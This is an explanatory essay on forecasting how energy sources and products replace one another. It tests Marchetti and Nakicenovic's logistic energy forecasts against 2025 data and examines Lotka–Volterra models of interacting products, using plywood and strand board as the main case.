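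The graph of world energy shares runs from 1860 to 1974. Coal, oil and gas all gained share at nearly the same rate, taking about 100 years to go from 1% to 50%, an α of 0.046 a year. Two world wars and a depression disturbed total consumption far more than the shares. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". France was an exception, with a twist in its curves during the Second World War, but they found that the curves fitted again if they cut out the five years of occupation.

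Marchetti and Nakicenovic's best evidence is a hindcast, in which they fitted the lines only to data from 1900 to 1920 and ran the model forward about 50 years. The forecast stayed close to the actual shares, except that gas was off by about 7 percentage points at the end. Gas had grown from 2% of the market in 1920 to a little under a fifth in the early 1970s, so the error was more than a third of its actual share. The forecast for the other fuels is still impressive given only 20 years of data. However, they had designed the procedure after seeing the data for the whole period, and they reported a hindcast from only one starting period.

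### Counting primary energy

Checking their forecasts against current figures requires counting primary energy the same way in both. Primary energy is energy as it enters the system, such as coal before a power plant burns it. A coal plant turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity and loses the rest as heat. A solar panel supplies electricity directly, so statisticians have to decide whether to count only that electricity or the fuel that a power plant would have burned to produce it.

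Our World in Data's *What's the difference between direct and substituted primary energy?* (2021) explains the substitution method, which divides electricity from non-fossil sources by the average efficiency of fossil power plants, about 0.4, to estimate the fuel those plants would need to generate it. The physical energy content method counts the electricity from wind, solar panels and hydropower, but for nuclear power it counts the reactor's heat, which is about three times the electricity. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) compares the two methods for 100 terawatt-hours of electricity. Solar counts as 250 terawatt-hours of primary energy by substitution and 100 by energy content, nuclear counts as 250 and about 300, and coal counts as 300 by both methods.

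The most widely used world figures come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that the review's publishers used the substitution method until 2024 and then switched to the energy content method. Marchetti and Nakicenovic converted nuclear electricity at an efficiency of 33%, as the Energy Institute does now, but they counted West German hydropower at its fuel equivalent. The substitution method is therefore probably closer to how they would have counted solar.

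### The forecasts and the outcome

The table's forecasts for coal, oil and gas, and the actual shares of those fuels at the end of the century, are as reported by Devezas and colleagues. The forecasts come from the similar graph that Marchetti had published in 1977. The energy content figures for 2025 are from the Energy Institute. The substitution figures convert the same data at an efficiency of 41%, the Energy Institute's estimate for thermal power plants.

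| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | 2025, energy content | 2025, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 6% (fast version 10%) | about 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Solar | negligible | negligible | 1.7% | 3.8% |

These totals leave out firewood that people gather or burn at home, which Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried to include. Adding it would lower every share a little but would not change the comparison.

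Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted a relatively rapid phase-out of coal, which has not happened. Coal's share was a little under 30% in 1974, and they forecast 10% for 2000. A straight logit line through those two points would reach about 3% in 2025, but the actual share is around nine times that. The world burned more coal in 2025 than in any earlier year.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic predicted the "unexpected dominance" of gas over the next 50 years, and Marchetti's 1977 graph gave it more than half the market by 2000. Its actual share has stayed at about a quarter since then.

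The nuclear forecast of 6% looks very accurate for 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic based it on the reactors that governments were building or planning, rather than on a fitted curve. Those reactors implied 5 to 10% by 1990, and the two researchers chose a lower figure to allow for delays. In their model, nuclear power keeps growing after that. A logit line from 1% in the early 1970s through 6% in 2000 reaches about a quarter of world energy in 2025, and the fast version reaches nearly half, but the actual share has fallen since 2000.

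Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast that solar, fusion and geothermal energy would play a negligible role for 50 years, until about 2029. Fusion still supplies nothing, and geothermal energy very little. Whether solar is still negligible depends on how energy is counted, which puts its share at either 1.7% or 3.8% of the total. The reasoning behind the forecast was wrong either way. They expected new sources to grow as slowly as coal and oil had, at about 0.046 a year on the logit scale, but solar's logit rose by 0.25 in 2025, more than five times as fast.

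Their national forecasts failed more clearly. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected oil to virtually disappear from the energy supplies of West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium by 2000. In 2025 oil supplied 42% of Germany's energy, 43% of Britain's and more than half in the other two countries. They also expected nuclear power to grow slightly more slowly in France than in West Germany. It now supplies 47% of French energy, while Germany has closed all its reactors. Government decisions influenced nuclear power's growth in the two countries far more than any common rate of substitution did.

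### Why the shares stopped moving

The lines on the world graph flattened between about 1975 and 1985. Devezas and colleagues date the change to the mid-1980s. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, sees the first deviations in coal and gas in the mid-1960s. He credits Stewart with first pointing out the flattening, in 1989. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil made a fuller case in 2000, arguing that after 1973 many forces had reshaped the system and replaced substitution with largely stable shares. Supporters of the model generally expected the deviations to disappear, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic's old institute was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002.

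The oil shocks of the 1970s are an obvious possible cause of the departure from the model. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had doubted that the price rises after 1973 would change the rates of substitution, because earlier price changes had not and because the prices of other fuels seemed to adjust quickly. Oil supplied 46% of the world's energy in 1973. According to the Energy Institute, oil consumption had been growing by 7.8% a year, but growth slowed to 2.2% a year until 1979. Consumption then fell and took ten years to recover. Coal, gas and nuclear power made up for part of the loss, so coal gained customers when the model predicted its steady decline.

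Marchetti attributed the shortfall in gas to government rules against burning it in power plants. The United States restricted gas in new power plants from 1978 to 1987, and the European Community had a similar policy from 1975 to 1991. These rules could account for some of the shortfall during the 1980s. But if they were the main cause, gas should have moved back towards its line after they ended, especially since power companies then built many gas plants. Instead, its share of world energy has barely changed in 25 years.

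Devezas and colleagues proposed that efficiency was the missing competitor. After the oil shocks, people replaced some energy with better equipment by insulating buildings and buying cars that used less fuel. To put this on the graph, Devezas and colleagues measured the world's economic output per unit of energy and treated the improvement since 1960 as an energy source. For example, if output per unit of energy has risen by a factor of 1.5, a fuel with 45% of the market gets an adjusted share of 45/1.5 = 30%. The other 15 points go to efficiency.

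The world's output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. Dividing the shares at the end of the century by 1.45 gives 26% for oil, 17% for coal and 17% for gas. The adjustment brings oil almost exactly to Marchetti's forecast of 25%, and coal about halfway to its forecast of 10%. Gas, which was already far below its forecast of 52%, falls further below it. Efficiency gets 27%, the largest share, which Marchetti had forecast for gas.

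It is sensible to treat efficiency as a competitor to fuel, because a company can respond to higher energy prices by switching fuels or by using less energy. But the adjusted curves are weak evidence that the logistic pattern continued. If a fuel's share stays constant while output per unit of energy rises by 2% a year, the adjustment alone makes its share fall by about 2% a year. Output per unit of energy also rises for reasons unrelated to better equipment, such as the growth of services, which use less energy than factories.

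Devezas and colleagues based their projection to 2020 on US government forecasts that output per unit of energy would rise about 2% a year and that the main fuels' shares would stay nearly constant. The forecast of nearly constant shares was good. But according to the Energy Institute's figures, economic output grew about 2.7% a year between 2015 and 2025 and energy supply grew 1.4%, so output per unit of energy rose only about 1.3% a year.

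Devezas and colleagues also merged oil and gas into one source, because companies find, extract and transport them in similar ways. This made the pattern up to 1974 more regular, with coal and then oil and gas each dominating for about a century. It didn't remove the flattening after 1974, and they had to account for efficiency to do that.

A simpler explanation for coal is that the world is made up of separate markets. The countries that now belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, used 70% of the world's energy in 1965 and 37% in 2025. Coal supplied 11% of their energy in 2025, close to the 10% that Marchetti had forecast for the whole world in 2000, but it supplied 37% in the other countries. China alone burned 56% of the world's coal. Coal declined in the rich countries while China industrialised with it, and a single line for the world cannot represent both. The assumption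 that a declining source stays in decline fails if the market expands into places where that source is the cheapest.

### Additions rather than replacements

The sociologists Richard York and Shannon Bell argued in 2019 that "energy transition" is a misleading name for what has happened so far, because new sources have mostly added to the energy supply while people have kept using the old ones in similar or larger amounts. Oil overtook coal, for example, but coal consumption kept growing. They concluded that the growth of renewable energy will not by itself eliminate fossil fuels, and that governments would also have to act directly to reduce their use.

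A graph of shares does not show whether the use of an old fuel is falling, because a product can lose share in a growing market while its sales rise. World energy demand has grown about sixfold in 75 years, and most of the substitutions that Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted did not reduce the use of the old fuel. The share may be the more useful figure for an oil company choosing where to invest, but the effect on the climate depends only on the quantity of each fuel used.

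The figures for 2025 support York and Bell. Wind and solar together added more energy than any single fuel, but Evans and Nam report that oil, coal, gas, nuclear power and hydropower also reached record highs. Measured by energy content, fossil fuels still provided more than half of the increase in total supply and made up 86% of the total, compared with 91% in 1986.

There are two objections to York and Bell's argument. First, fossil fuel use would have grown faster without wind and solar, because a unit of their electricity can save more than two units of fuel in a power plant. The argument is about actual quantities, and fossil fuel use still grew, but the new sources have replaced some fuel that would otherwise have been burned. Second, the pattern is not universal. Europe's consumption of fossil fuels fell by 15% over the past decade while its renewable supply grew by more than 5% a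 year. Total energy use in Europe was also shrinking, which makes replacement much easier. Where demand is growing quickly, a new source has to cover that growth before it can reduce the use of older ones.

### A refit with data since 1965

Modis concluded that Marchetti's picture was "unquestionably no longer valid" and did a new analysis with data from 1965 to 2020. He found that only oil, of the four main fuels on the old graph, had roughly followed the forecast, and even oil had departed from it over the last 15 years. He judged the oil forecast less harshly than Devezas and colleagues did because he compared the data with the version Marchetti published in 1987.

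His new graph has five competitors: coal and oil together, natural gas, nuclear power, hydropower, and all other renewables. He combined coal and oil because both pollute heavily, both are losing share, and one has tended to gain when the other lost. With this grouping, four of the five logits follow roughly straight lines from 1965. The logit for nuclear power rises to a peak, then falls, and is straight only from 2012. He forecast the combined share of coal and oil, and the share of nuclear power, from lines fitted to 2012–2020.

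Modis also changed which source is assigned the remainder. The 1979 procedure assigns it to the oldest source that is still growing. Modis assigned it to renewables, the youngest, so his forecast for them is 100% minus the other four shares. Within renewables, he first assigned the remainder to wind, and after 2023 to solar.

The resulting forecast is very different from the 1979 one. By 2050 coal and oil together, gas, and renewables each have about 30% of the market, with hydropower at 7% and nuclear power at 4%. Coal does not disappear, gas gains share only slowly, and solar supplies 26% of the world's energy. To get quantities, Modis multiplied the shares by a separate logistic forecast of total energy use.

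His forecast for 2025 can now be compared with the outcome. His data were counted by the substitution method, so the actual figures in the table are the Energy Institute's, converted in the same way as before.

| Source | Modis's forecast for 2025 (exajoules) | Actual 2025 (exajoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 332 | 367 |
| Natural gas | 160 | 151 |
| Nuclear | 27 | 25 |
| Hydropower | 42 | 39 |
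| Wind | 24 | 24 |
| Solar | 26 | 25 |
| Other renewables | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 620 | 642 |

Modis's forecasts for wind and solar are very good. He expected solar to overtake wind after 2024, and it did so in 2025, generating 2,811 terawatt-hours against wind's 2,714. Counting solar by energy content would make his forecast look 2.6 times too high, but only because of the difference in units.

The forecast's main failure was on coal and oil, whose actual supply was 35 exajoules higher than predicted, more than all the energy from solar. Renewables grew as forecast but did not displace coal and oil, which is what York and Bell would have expected. The forecast for total energy was also too low. The actual total was 642 exajoules, while the upper limit of Modis's 90% band was 631, about 1.8% above his forecast.

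The pandemic probably explains part of the error. Modis fitted the decline of coal and oil to only nine years of data ending in 2020, when people travelled much less. An unusually low reading at the end of a short series makes the fitted line too steep. His error was larger for oil, the main transport fuel, than for coal. He forecast 175 exajoules of oil, and the actual figure was 201. For coal he forecast 157, and the actual figure was 166.

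The forecast for renewables as a group was also accurate partly by luck. It is what remains after the other four shares are subtracted from 100%, so it contains their errors. Modis's share for coal and oil was 3.6 percentage points too low, while those for gas, hydropower and nuclear power were together 3.5 points too high. These errors nearly cancelled, so the forecast for renewables was 9.5% of the market and the actual share was 9.4%. The errors may not cancel in the forecasts for 2035 and 2050.

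The choice of groups is harder to defend. Devezas and colleagues combined oil with gas because of how companies produce them, and Modis combined oil with coal because of how much they pollute. Both reasons are plausible, and both groupings made the lines straighter for the years in question. But there are 203 ways to sort six energy sources into groups, and some would probably give fairly straight lines by chance. Modis objects that grouping oil with gas works only up to the mid-1970s unless efficiency is added. By the same standard, his own grouping works only if coal and oil return to the line he drew for them, and in the first five years they moved away from it.

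## Plywood and strand board: products that raise or lower each other's growth

In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's energy model, a source that has begun to decline keeps declining at the same rate regardless of what happens to its rivals. A more flexible model gives each product its own growth equation, with a term through which the other product's sales can raise or lower its growth. Utterback and Pistorius (1997), in *Multi-mode interaction among technologies*, argued that "competition" is too narrow a word for the relation between an old technology and a new one, because either can also make the other grow faster. Utterback's most detailed case is plywood and oriented strand board, a cheaper building panel pressed from layers of glued wood strands.

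The method uses the Lotka–Volterra equations. According to *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (2021), the American demographer A. J. Lotka proposed them in 1920 for a hypothetical chemical reaction. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra arrived at them independently in 1926 while trying to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic after the First World War.

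### One growth equation for each product

Let N be the yearly sales of one product and P the yearly sales of the other:

dN/dt = a₁N − b₁N² + c₁₂NP

dP/dt = a₂P − b₂P² + c₂₁PN

The a and b terms describe what each product would do alone, and the c terms describe what the other product does to it. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025) gives the letters much the same meaning in a study of hybrid technologies. If c₁₂ is zero, the first equation can be rewritten as

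dN/dt = a₁N(1 − N/(a₁/b₁))

This is the ordinary logistic, with rate α = a₁ and ceiling M = a₁/b₁. Dividing the full equation by N shows what changes when c₁₂ is not zero:

(1/N) dN/dt = a₁ − b₁N + c₁₂P

Each unit of P changes N's percentage growth rate by c₁₂. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, at N = (a₁ + c₁₂P)/b₁. This ceiling on N changes whenever the other product's sales change.

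Pistorius and Utterback (1996), in *A Lotka-Volterra model for multi-mode technological interaction*, defined three modes by the signs of the two c terms. In competition both are negative, so each product slows the other's growth. In symbiosis both are positive, so each speeds the other's growth. In the predator–prey mode one is positive and the other negative, so one product grows faster because of the second product's sales, while the second grows more slowly because of the first's.

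For example, suppose that a = 0.5 and b = 0.005 for both products, so that either one alone would level off at 100. The table shows where they settle for different values of c.

| Effect of P on N (c₁₂) | Effect of N on P (c₂₁) | Mode | N settles at | P settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no interaction | 100 | 100 |
| −0.002 | −0.002 | competition | 71 | 71 |
| +0.002 | +0.002 | symbiosis | 167 | 167 |
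| +0.002 | −0.002 | predator–prey | 121 | 52 |
| 0 | −0.002 | one-sided competition | 100 | 60 |

These values come from setting both growth rates to zero and solving for N, with a matching formula for P:

N = (a₁b₂ + a₂c₁₂)/(b₁b₂ − c₁₂c₂₁)

In the competition row, a product with sales of 71 loses 36 points of its 50% growth rate to its own size and the other 14 to its rival. The two products together sell 143, more than either would alone, because a unit of the rival's sales lowers a product's growth rate less than a unit of its own sales does. *Comeback kids* (2014) notes that lasting coexistence of several generations of a technology is not rare. In the one-sided row, N follows a plain logistic and only P needs the longer equation. *On inverse product cannibalisation* (2018) develops a model for such asymmetric cases, which also reduces to separate single curves when the interaction is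 zero.

The products settle at these levels only if the interaction is weak enough. With c = +0.006 for both, the boost each product gets from the other outweighs its self-limitation, and sales grow without limit. In the model, two products that start at 10 reach infinite sales in under eight years. *A Dynamic Model of Competition* (Escobido, 2009), an MIT thesis that Utterback supervised, also finds unbounded growth under strong symbiosis. A fitted model with symbiosis this strong may describe a few years of growth, but it is useless for a long forecast.

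### When the larger product wins

If c = −0.008 for both products, competition is stronger than self-limitation. The products could in principle balance at 38 each, but the balance is unstable. If one is slightly ahead, it holds back its rival more than the rival holds it back, and its lead widens. Starting from 10 and 5, the larger product rises to 100, while the smaller one peaks at 18 in year 7 and then dies out. Swapping the starting sizes would swap the result, because the products are otherwise identical. Escobido reaches the same conclusion for what he calls the "winner-take-all" case.

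This is a problem for Fisher and Pry's idea that a replacement will run to completion once it has reached a few per cent of the market. In this example, a newcomer with sales of 5 against an incumbent's 95 would shrink by 28% a year. With the weaker competition of c = −0.002, the same newcomer would grow by 28% a year, and the two products would end up with equal sales.

Fisher and Pry's model corresponds to a special case on the border between these two. Suppose that a unit of either product takes up the same amount of room in the market, so that both growth rates contain the same crowding term:

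(1/N) dN/dt = a₁ − b(N + P)

(1/P) dP/dt = a₂ − b(N + P)

The two growth rates then always differ by a₁ − a₂, and this constant difference makes the market shares logistic. The product with the higher a eventually takes the whole market, whatever the starting sizes. This explains why Fisher and Pry's method works well for two kinds of steel sold to the same customers. It is less suitable where a product's own sales limit its growth more than its rival's sales do, as can happen when the two are best at different jobs.

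### Patterns outside the S-curve

A logistic curve rises towards a fixed ceiling. The linked equations can produce that, and also several paths that no single logistic can follow.

A product's sales can rise and then fall, as the smaller product's did in the strong-competition example. They can also overshoot the level they can sustain. If N has reached 100 when a rival with c = −0.002 arrives, N falls to 71, so its peak was 40% above its sustainable level. If the new product has c = +0.002 instead, N climbs from 100 to 167. A forecaster who saw only N's sales might fit a second logistic to this climb and look for a new market to explain it, when the cause is the other product's success.

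Damped swings, in which sales repeatedly pass their final level by smaller and smaller amounts, occur only if one c is positive, the other is negative, and the two products have different values of a. Suppose that the gaining product has a = 0.1 and c = +0.01, the losing one has a = 0.5 and c = −0.01, and b is 0.005 for both. The gaining product settles at 44 and the losing one at 12. Near those levels a full swing takes about 29 years, and each overshoot is roughly an eighth the size of the previous one, in the opposite direction. Only the first overshoot would stand out from ordinary noise.

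More elaborate systems may never settle. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) simulates a network of related technologies in which new supply uses up unmet demand, as predators eat prey. Satisfied demand attracts investment, investment creates more supply, and strong demand for one technology enlarges the markets of its neighbours. The simulated markets go through irregular booms and busts without any outside shock, but the model does not show that any real industry works this way.

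There are other ways to model rise and fall. In 1987 John Norton and Frank Bass proposed equations for successive generations of a product, such as memory chips of growing capacity. Langrené and colleagues give the equation for the first generation, which with m₁ for its potential sales is

S₁ = m₁F(t₁)(1 − F(t₂))

Here F is the completed fraction of a Bass curve, and t₁ and t₂ are the times since the first and second generations launched. First-generation sales follow an ordinary S-curve until the second generation arrives and takes a growing fraction of them. The model needs no separate interaction coefficient, but it cannot represent a new generation that increases sales of the old one.

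### Fitting one curve to the rising part

A single curve can badly mislead a forecaster about the smaller product in the strong-competition example. If the forecaster fits a logistic in year 6 through the product's sales in years 0, 3 and 6, the three-reading formula gives a ceiling of about 20.

| Year | Larger product | Smaller product | Logistic fitted to the smaller product |
|---|---|---|---|
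| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 28 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 48 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 65 | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| 15 | 81 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 92 | 2.5 | 19.7 |

Sales are about to peak, and 14 years later the forecast is eight times too high, even though the curve fits the data well. It is within 2% of actual sales in every year up to year 6, and the percentage growth rate has fallen steadily, as Yule's rule requires. The data also run well past the midpoint, which *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) gives as the minimum for fitting a logistic. By Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb, the forecaster could be 90% confident that the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one.

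A single curve also fails for the larger product. The same method gives it a ceiling of 61, because the rival was limiting its sales at the time. Its sales later rise to 100 as the rival disappears.

The smaller product's growth slowed because its rival was growing, but the logistic model assumes that growth slows only because a product is filling its own market. If the forecaster had plotted the rival's sales on the same graph, they would have had a reason to doubt the forecast in year 6. Making a new forecast would still have required an estimate of c.

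### Plywood meets a cheaper panel

Plywood was a specialty product in the late 1800s, and demand for it rose quickly after the Second World War. Its makers needed large, straight trees without knots. By 1980 such trees had become scarce, and their price had risen by 60% in five years, according to Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz (2018), in *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations*. Strand board could be made from small, common trees, and it was cheaper, stronger and stiffer than plywood of the same thickness. *Oriented-strand-board*, a US Forest Service article, presented it as a competitor to plywood.

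The market was also expanding, so both panels had room to grow for a long time. Forisk (2019), a forestry consultancy, reports that the combined output of structural panels in the United States and Canada rose from nearly 17 billion square feet in the late 1960s to more than 36 billion in 2018.

In 1990 Henry Montrey and Utterback compared early sales of the new panels with those of plywood decades before, and forecast that the new panels would grow at least as fast. People in the industry thought this optimistic, but it turned out to be too cautious. The forecast used plywood's growth curve and had no interaction term. It helped persuade managers to take strand board seriously.

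Pistorius and Utterback (1995), in *The death knells of mature technologies*, added American investment in housing to the sales data for 1964 to 1990. The ups and downs of house building affected plywood sales almost exclusively, while sales of the new panels grew steadily.

The 2018 study extended the data to 2014 with figures from a United Nations timber database. Yilmaz wrote a Matlab program that solves the linked equations and searches for the coefficients that best match the sales figures. Earlier work had fixed the signs of the c terms in advance, but Yilmaz's program estimates them along with the sizes, so the data determine the mode. The program fits a decade of data at a time, so the coefficients can change over the 50 years.

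In the fits, the two panels were in symbiosis until 1973. From then until 1999 the main mode was predator–prey, with strand board always the predator, though symbiosis returned for some periods. After 1999 the panels competed. Utterback and colleagues had expected this progression from symbiosis to competition. They also found that the coefficients shrank over time.

This is an interesting result, but there are several reasons to doubt that it describes what the panels did to each other.

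The first concerns the early symbiosis. The database counts strand board together with waferboard, an older and weaker panel made of wood flakes. Utterback and colleagues describe strand board as still under development in about 1980, so any symbiosis before 1973 must have been between plywood and waferboard. Waferboard sold in small quantities, so it seems unlikely to have raised plywood's growth much.

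Small quantities may also explain why the coefficients shrank. Strand board affects plywood's growth rate through the product c₁₂P, so c₁₂ can fall as P rises without the effect getting weaker. If strand board sales of 0.1 billion square feet accompany an extra percentage point of plywood growth, the fit gives c₁₂ = 0.1. If sales of 10 billion accompany the same extra point, it gives 0.001.

House building is probably the most important problem, because it drives sales of both panels and the equations leave it out. Suppose strand board has no effect on plywood. During a building boom, plywood's growth speeds up from 2% to 4% and then 6% a year, while strand board sales rise from 1 to 2 and then 3 billion square feet. If we ignore the b term, fitting plywood's growth rate to strand board sales gives c₁₂ = +0.02, so strand board appears to raise plywood's growth. Later the boom fades and plywood's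 growth slows from 6% to 4% and then 2%, while strand board sales keep rising from 4 to 5 and then 6 billion. The fit now gives c₁₂ = −0.02, so strand board appears to lower plywood's growth.

Utterback and colleagues observe that the mode shifted from symbiosis to predator–prey each time construction fell, and that symbiosis seemed to return when construction recovered. They warn that matching causes to outcomes after the fact does not rule out other explanations, and say that outside events may explain why competition grew stronger in the last years of the data. American housing starts fell by almost three quarters between 2005 and 2009, which would have depressed sales of both panels even if neither had affected the other.

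A simple remedy would be to add house building to each growth equation as a separate term and see whether the c terms keep their signs. Strand board took much of plywood's market, and Forisk reports that it was still gaining share in the United States after the recession. It is unclear whether strand board first helped plywood to grow.

### Ice, vacuum tubes and the case for early symbiosis

Utterback and colleagues also support the idea of early symbiosis with historical examples that do not depend on the equations. In the nineteenth century, Americans cut ice from ponds in winter and stored it for the summer. Machine-made ice appeared in the 1860s. It was more expensive, but it was available all year and in hot places far from frozen ponds. By 1879 the southern states had 30 ice plants. With a dependable supply, meatpackers and food merchants came to rely on refrigeration, and sales of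 harvested ice tripled before they eventually declined.

Sales of vacuum tubes likewise grew for at least 15 years after the transistor reached the market. Early transistors were expensive and could not handle much power, so they went into new products such as hearing aids and portable radios. Some televisions used both tubes and transistors.

The ice example is persuasive because the mechanism is clear. Machine-made ice filled the gaps that had made refrigeration unreliable. The case for tubes is weaker. Television sets, which each contained many tubes, spread through American homes in the 1950s, so tube sales would have boomed without the transistor. An old product's growth after a new one appears does not by itself show that the new one helped.

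Even if the sequence were common, it would be hard to use for forecasting. Utterback and colleagues suggest to managers that a growth spurt in a mature product might mean it is about to meet a predator, but the product might also be growing faster for unrelated reasons. Each coefficient is also an average over about ten years, so a manager would not learn that symbiosis had ended until several years later.

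### Too many coefficients for the data

The simplest way to estimate an interaction is to regress the percentage growth rate of N on both N and P, rather than on N alone. The intercept is a₁, the coefficient on N is −b₁ and the coefficient on P is c₁₂. For two products this means six coefficients, or eight parameters if the forecaster fits whole curves, which adds a starting level for each. Two separate logistics need six parameters. Ten years of data on two products provide only 20 readings.

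The larger problem is that the sales of two growing products often rise together. Suppose that P always equals N. The growth rate of N is then a₁ − (b₁ − c₁₂)N, and the data determine only the difference b₁ − c₁₂. In the symbiosis example that difference is 0.003. A model with b = 0.003 and no interaction fits the same data perfectly, and so does a competition model with b = 0.001 and c = −0.002. In the competition model, each product limits the other more than itself, so a product with even a slight advantage would eventually drive out the other. All three models describe the past identically, but only the first two predict that both products will settle at 167.

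Real series are never exactly proportional, but even a fairly clear difference between them may not help much in estimating the coefficients. In the weak-competition example, with c = −0.002, products that start at 20 and 10 reach 38 and 21 in year 2, and 57 and 35 in year 4. N's growth rate is 38.0%, 26.7% and 14.3% in years 0, 2 and 4, and solving three equations recovers the true coefficients. The table shows what happens if the growth rate in year 2 is off by one percentage point.

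| N's growth rate in year 2 | Estimated b₁ | Estimated c₁₂ | Estimated ceiling of N alone | Apparent effect of P on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.7% | 0.0093 | +0.0044 | 56 | helps |
| 26.7% (exact) | 0.0050 | −0.0020 | 100 | harms |
| 27.7% | 0.0007 | −0.0084 | about 690 | harms strongly |

Sales statistics are rarely accurate enough to measure a growth rate to within one percentage point. Collecting more readings would reduce the error if the coefficients stayed the same during that time.

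Research on biological populations is more optimistic in principle. *Inferring birth versus death dynamics for ecological interactions in stochastic heterogeneous populations* (2024) concludes that the growth rates, ceilings and interaction terms can be identified with an appropriate amount of data. But *Designing experimental conditions to use the Lotka-Volterra model* (2022), on tumour cells, warns that practical problems can prevent this even when it is possible in theory. A laboratory can grow each kind of cell alone and then mix them in different proportions, which breaks the link between the two series. Forecasters cannot observe how plywood would have grown in the 1970s without strand board.

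Additional data on the interaction itself would help. *Fitting stochastic predator-prey models using both population density and kill rate data* (2019) finds that counts of prey killed can make up for uninformative population figures. It conjectures that competing populations that settle at a steady level will need such data more than populations that keep cycling. The market equivalent would be a survey asking builders who switched from plywood to strand board why they did so. A few hundred answers might determine the sign of c₁₂ better than another decade of sales data.

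A close fit does not show that a model has the right interactions. Calleja-Solanas, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight*, simulated populations in which the interactions involve more than two species at once. In some cases a model with only pairwise interactions reproduced their data accurately, so an ecologist who trusted the fit would draw the wrong conclusion about which species affect which. Leaving out a product can mislead analysts in the same way. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* discusses the logistic replacement of horse-drawn carriages by cars. The historian Frank Geels objected that this account omits electric trams and bicycles, which influenced the car's development without taking over the market.

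### Coefficients that change

Utterback and colleagues see the changing coefficients as a main finding, since most models assume that they are constant. For a forecaster, they are mainly a difficulty, because running the equations forward from today's sales then requires predicting the coefficients too. In the symmetric example, a shift from +0.002 to −0.002 lowers the final level from 167 to 71.

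Escobido tried to explain the change instead of only measuring it. In his model, each c depends on the sizes of the two products through two functions, one for the benefits of their interaction and one for the harms, so the mode can shift by itself as the products grow. His example is the hard disk. At first, 3.5-inch drives went into portable computers and 5.25-inch drives into desktops. Both grew until the smaller drive became good enough for cheap desktops. The model adds parameters for each product, and Escobido deliberately left data collection to others.

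A newer approach keeps the equations but lets a neural network learn from the data how the interaction terms vary over time. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) applies it to biological populations, where constant interactions may be too restrictive. The method is flexible but needs far more data than the few dozen yearly figures in most product histories. It also does not predict how the interaction will change after the data end.

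### Recorded music

Utterback and colleagues took recorded music as their second example. Yilmaz had developed the software for his MIT thesis, *Technology strategies for transitioning from products to services* (2017), and used it to study how listeners moved from one format to the next. According to the slides for *The dynamics of competition and the diffusion of innovations*, the model covers 40 years of recording data. Yilmaz, Utterback and Pistorius returned to the industry's move from products to services in *The Dynamics of the Diffusion of Innovations* (2020).

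Music streaming is hard to compare with records and compact discs because it is sold differently. Analysts can compare yearly sales of records and discs because people buy both as objects, but a streaming subscriber pays a monthly fee for as much music as they want. Utterback and colleagues ask how a month of streaming compares with an hour or two of music on a disc, and call the question a "difficult conundrum".

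The problem is similar to comparing counts of tractors and horses. A fixed conversion rate between subscriptions and discs would change the size of c₁₂ but not its sign. But the amount subscribers listen to and the number of discs they would otherwise have bought can change from year to year, and a changing rate can reverse the sign. Revenue gives a common unit, but it mixes changes in listening with changes in price.

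### Do linked equations forecast better?

Utterback and colleagues write that several researchers have found the Lotka–Volterra model better than other models. They do not test this on the panels, and they say they are building scenarios rather than forecasts. The 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* nevertheless lists the 1997 version of the equations among methods for extrapolating trends.

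A proper test would fit both a plain logistic and the linked equations to data up to some date, then compare their forecasts for later years. The plywood study does not include one, and the closest comparisons do not test this directly. *Forecasting* (2020) describes work by Guseo and Mortarino on cimetidine and ranitidine, two stomach drugs that competed in Italy. Their model let each drug's sales influence the other's, and it gave more realistic forecasts than a more restricted competition model. Both models included a rival, so the result does not show how much accounting for one improves a forecast.

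*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) does test a single S-curve on later data. A Bass model fitted to an early stage of adoption missed the number of new adopters in later quarters by 47% on average. The best alternative, which modeled individual households weighing whether to buy now or wait, missed by 16%, but it used much more detailed data. This result is evidence against fitting an S-curve too early, and the linked equations have the same weakness when fitted early.

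Savio, De Giovanni and Guidolin (2022), in *Modelling Energy Transition in Germany*, linked the use of coal, gas and renewables in Germany. Their model has 17 parameters, even though it assumes that any two of the sources have the same effect on the third. It explains 99% of the variation in the data from 1964 to 2020, the period used to fit it. A model with so many parameters should fit smooth series closely.

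At least one study has made a genuine forecast for structural panels. *Adoption, Diffusion and Substitution of Structural Wood Panels* (1998) treated the panels as three or four successive generations and modelled both the growth of each generation and its loss of share to the next. It forecast that strand board would keep growing for another five to ten years while plywood declined. Strand board did grow until the housing crash. However, the model was one-way, meaning that a new panel could only take sales from an old one, and by 1998 a plain share curve would probably have given the same forecast.

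## Wind and solar power: growth driven by policy

For decades, wind turbines and solar panels were a more expensive way to generate electricity than coal or gas. Unlike strand board, which builders bought because it was cheaper than plywood, they spread because governments subsidised them or guaranteed a price for their output. If governments cut that support, growth may slow long before the market is full, then speed up again a few years later.

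### A ceiling that lasted about five years

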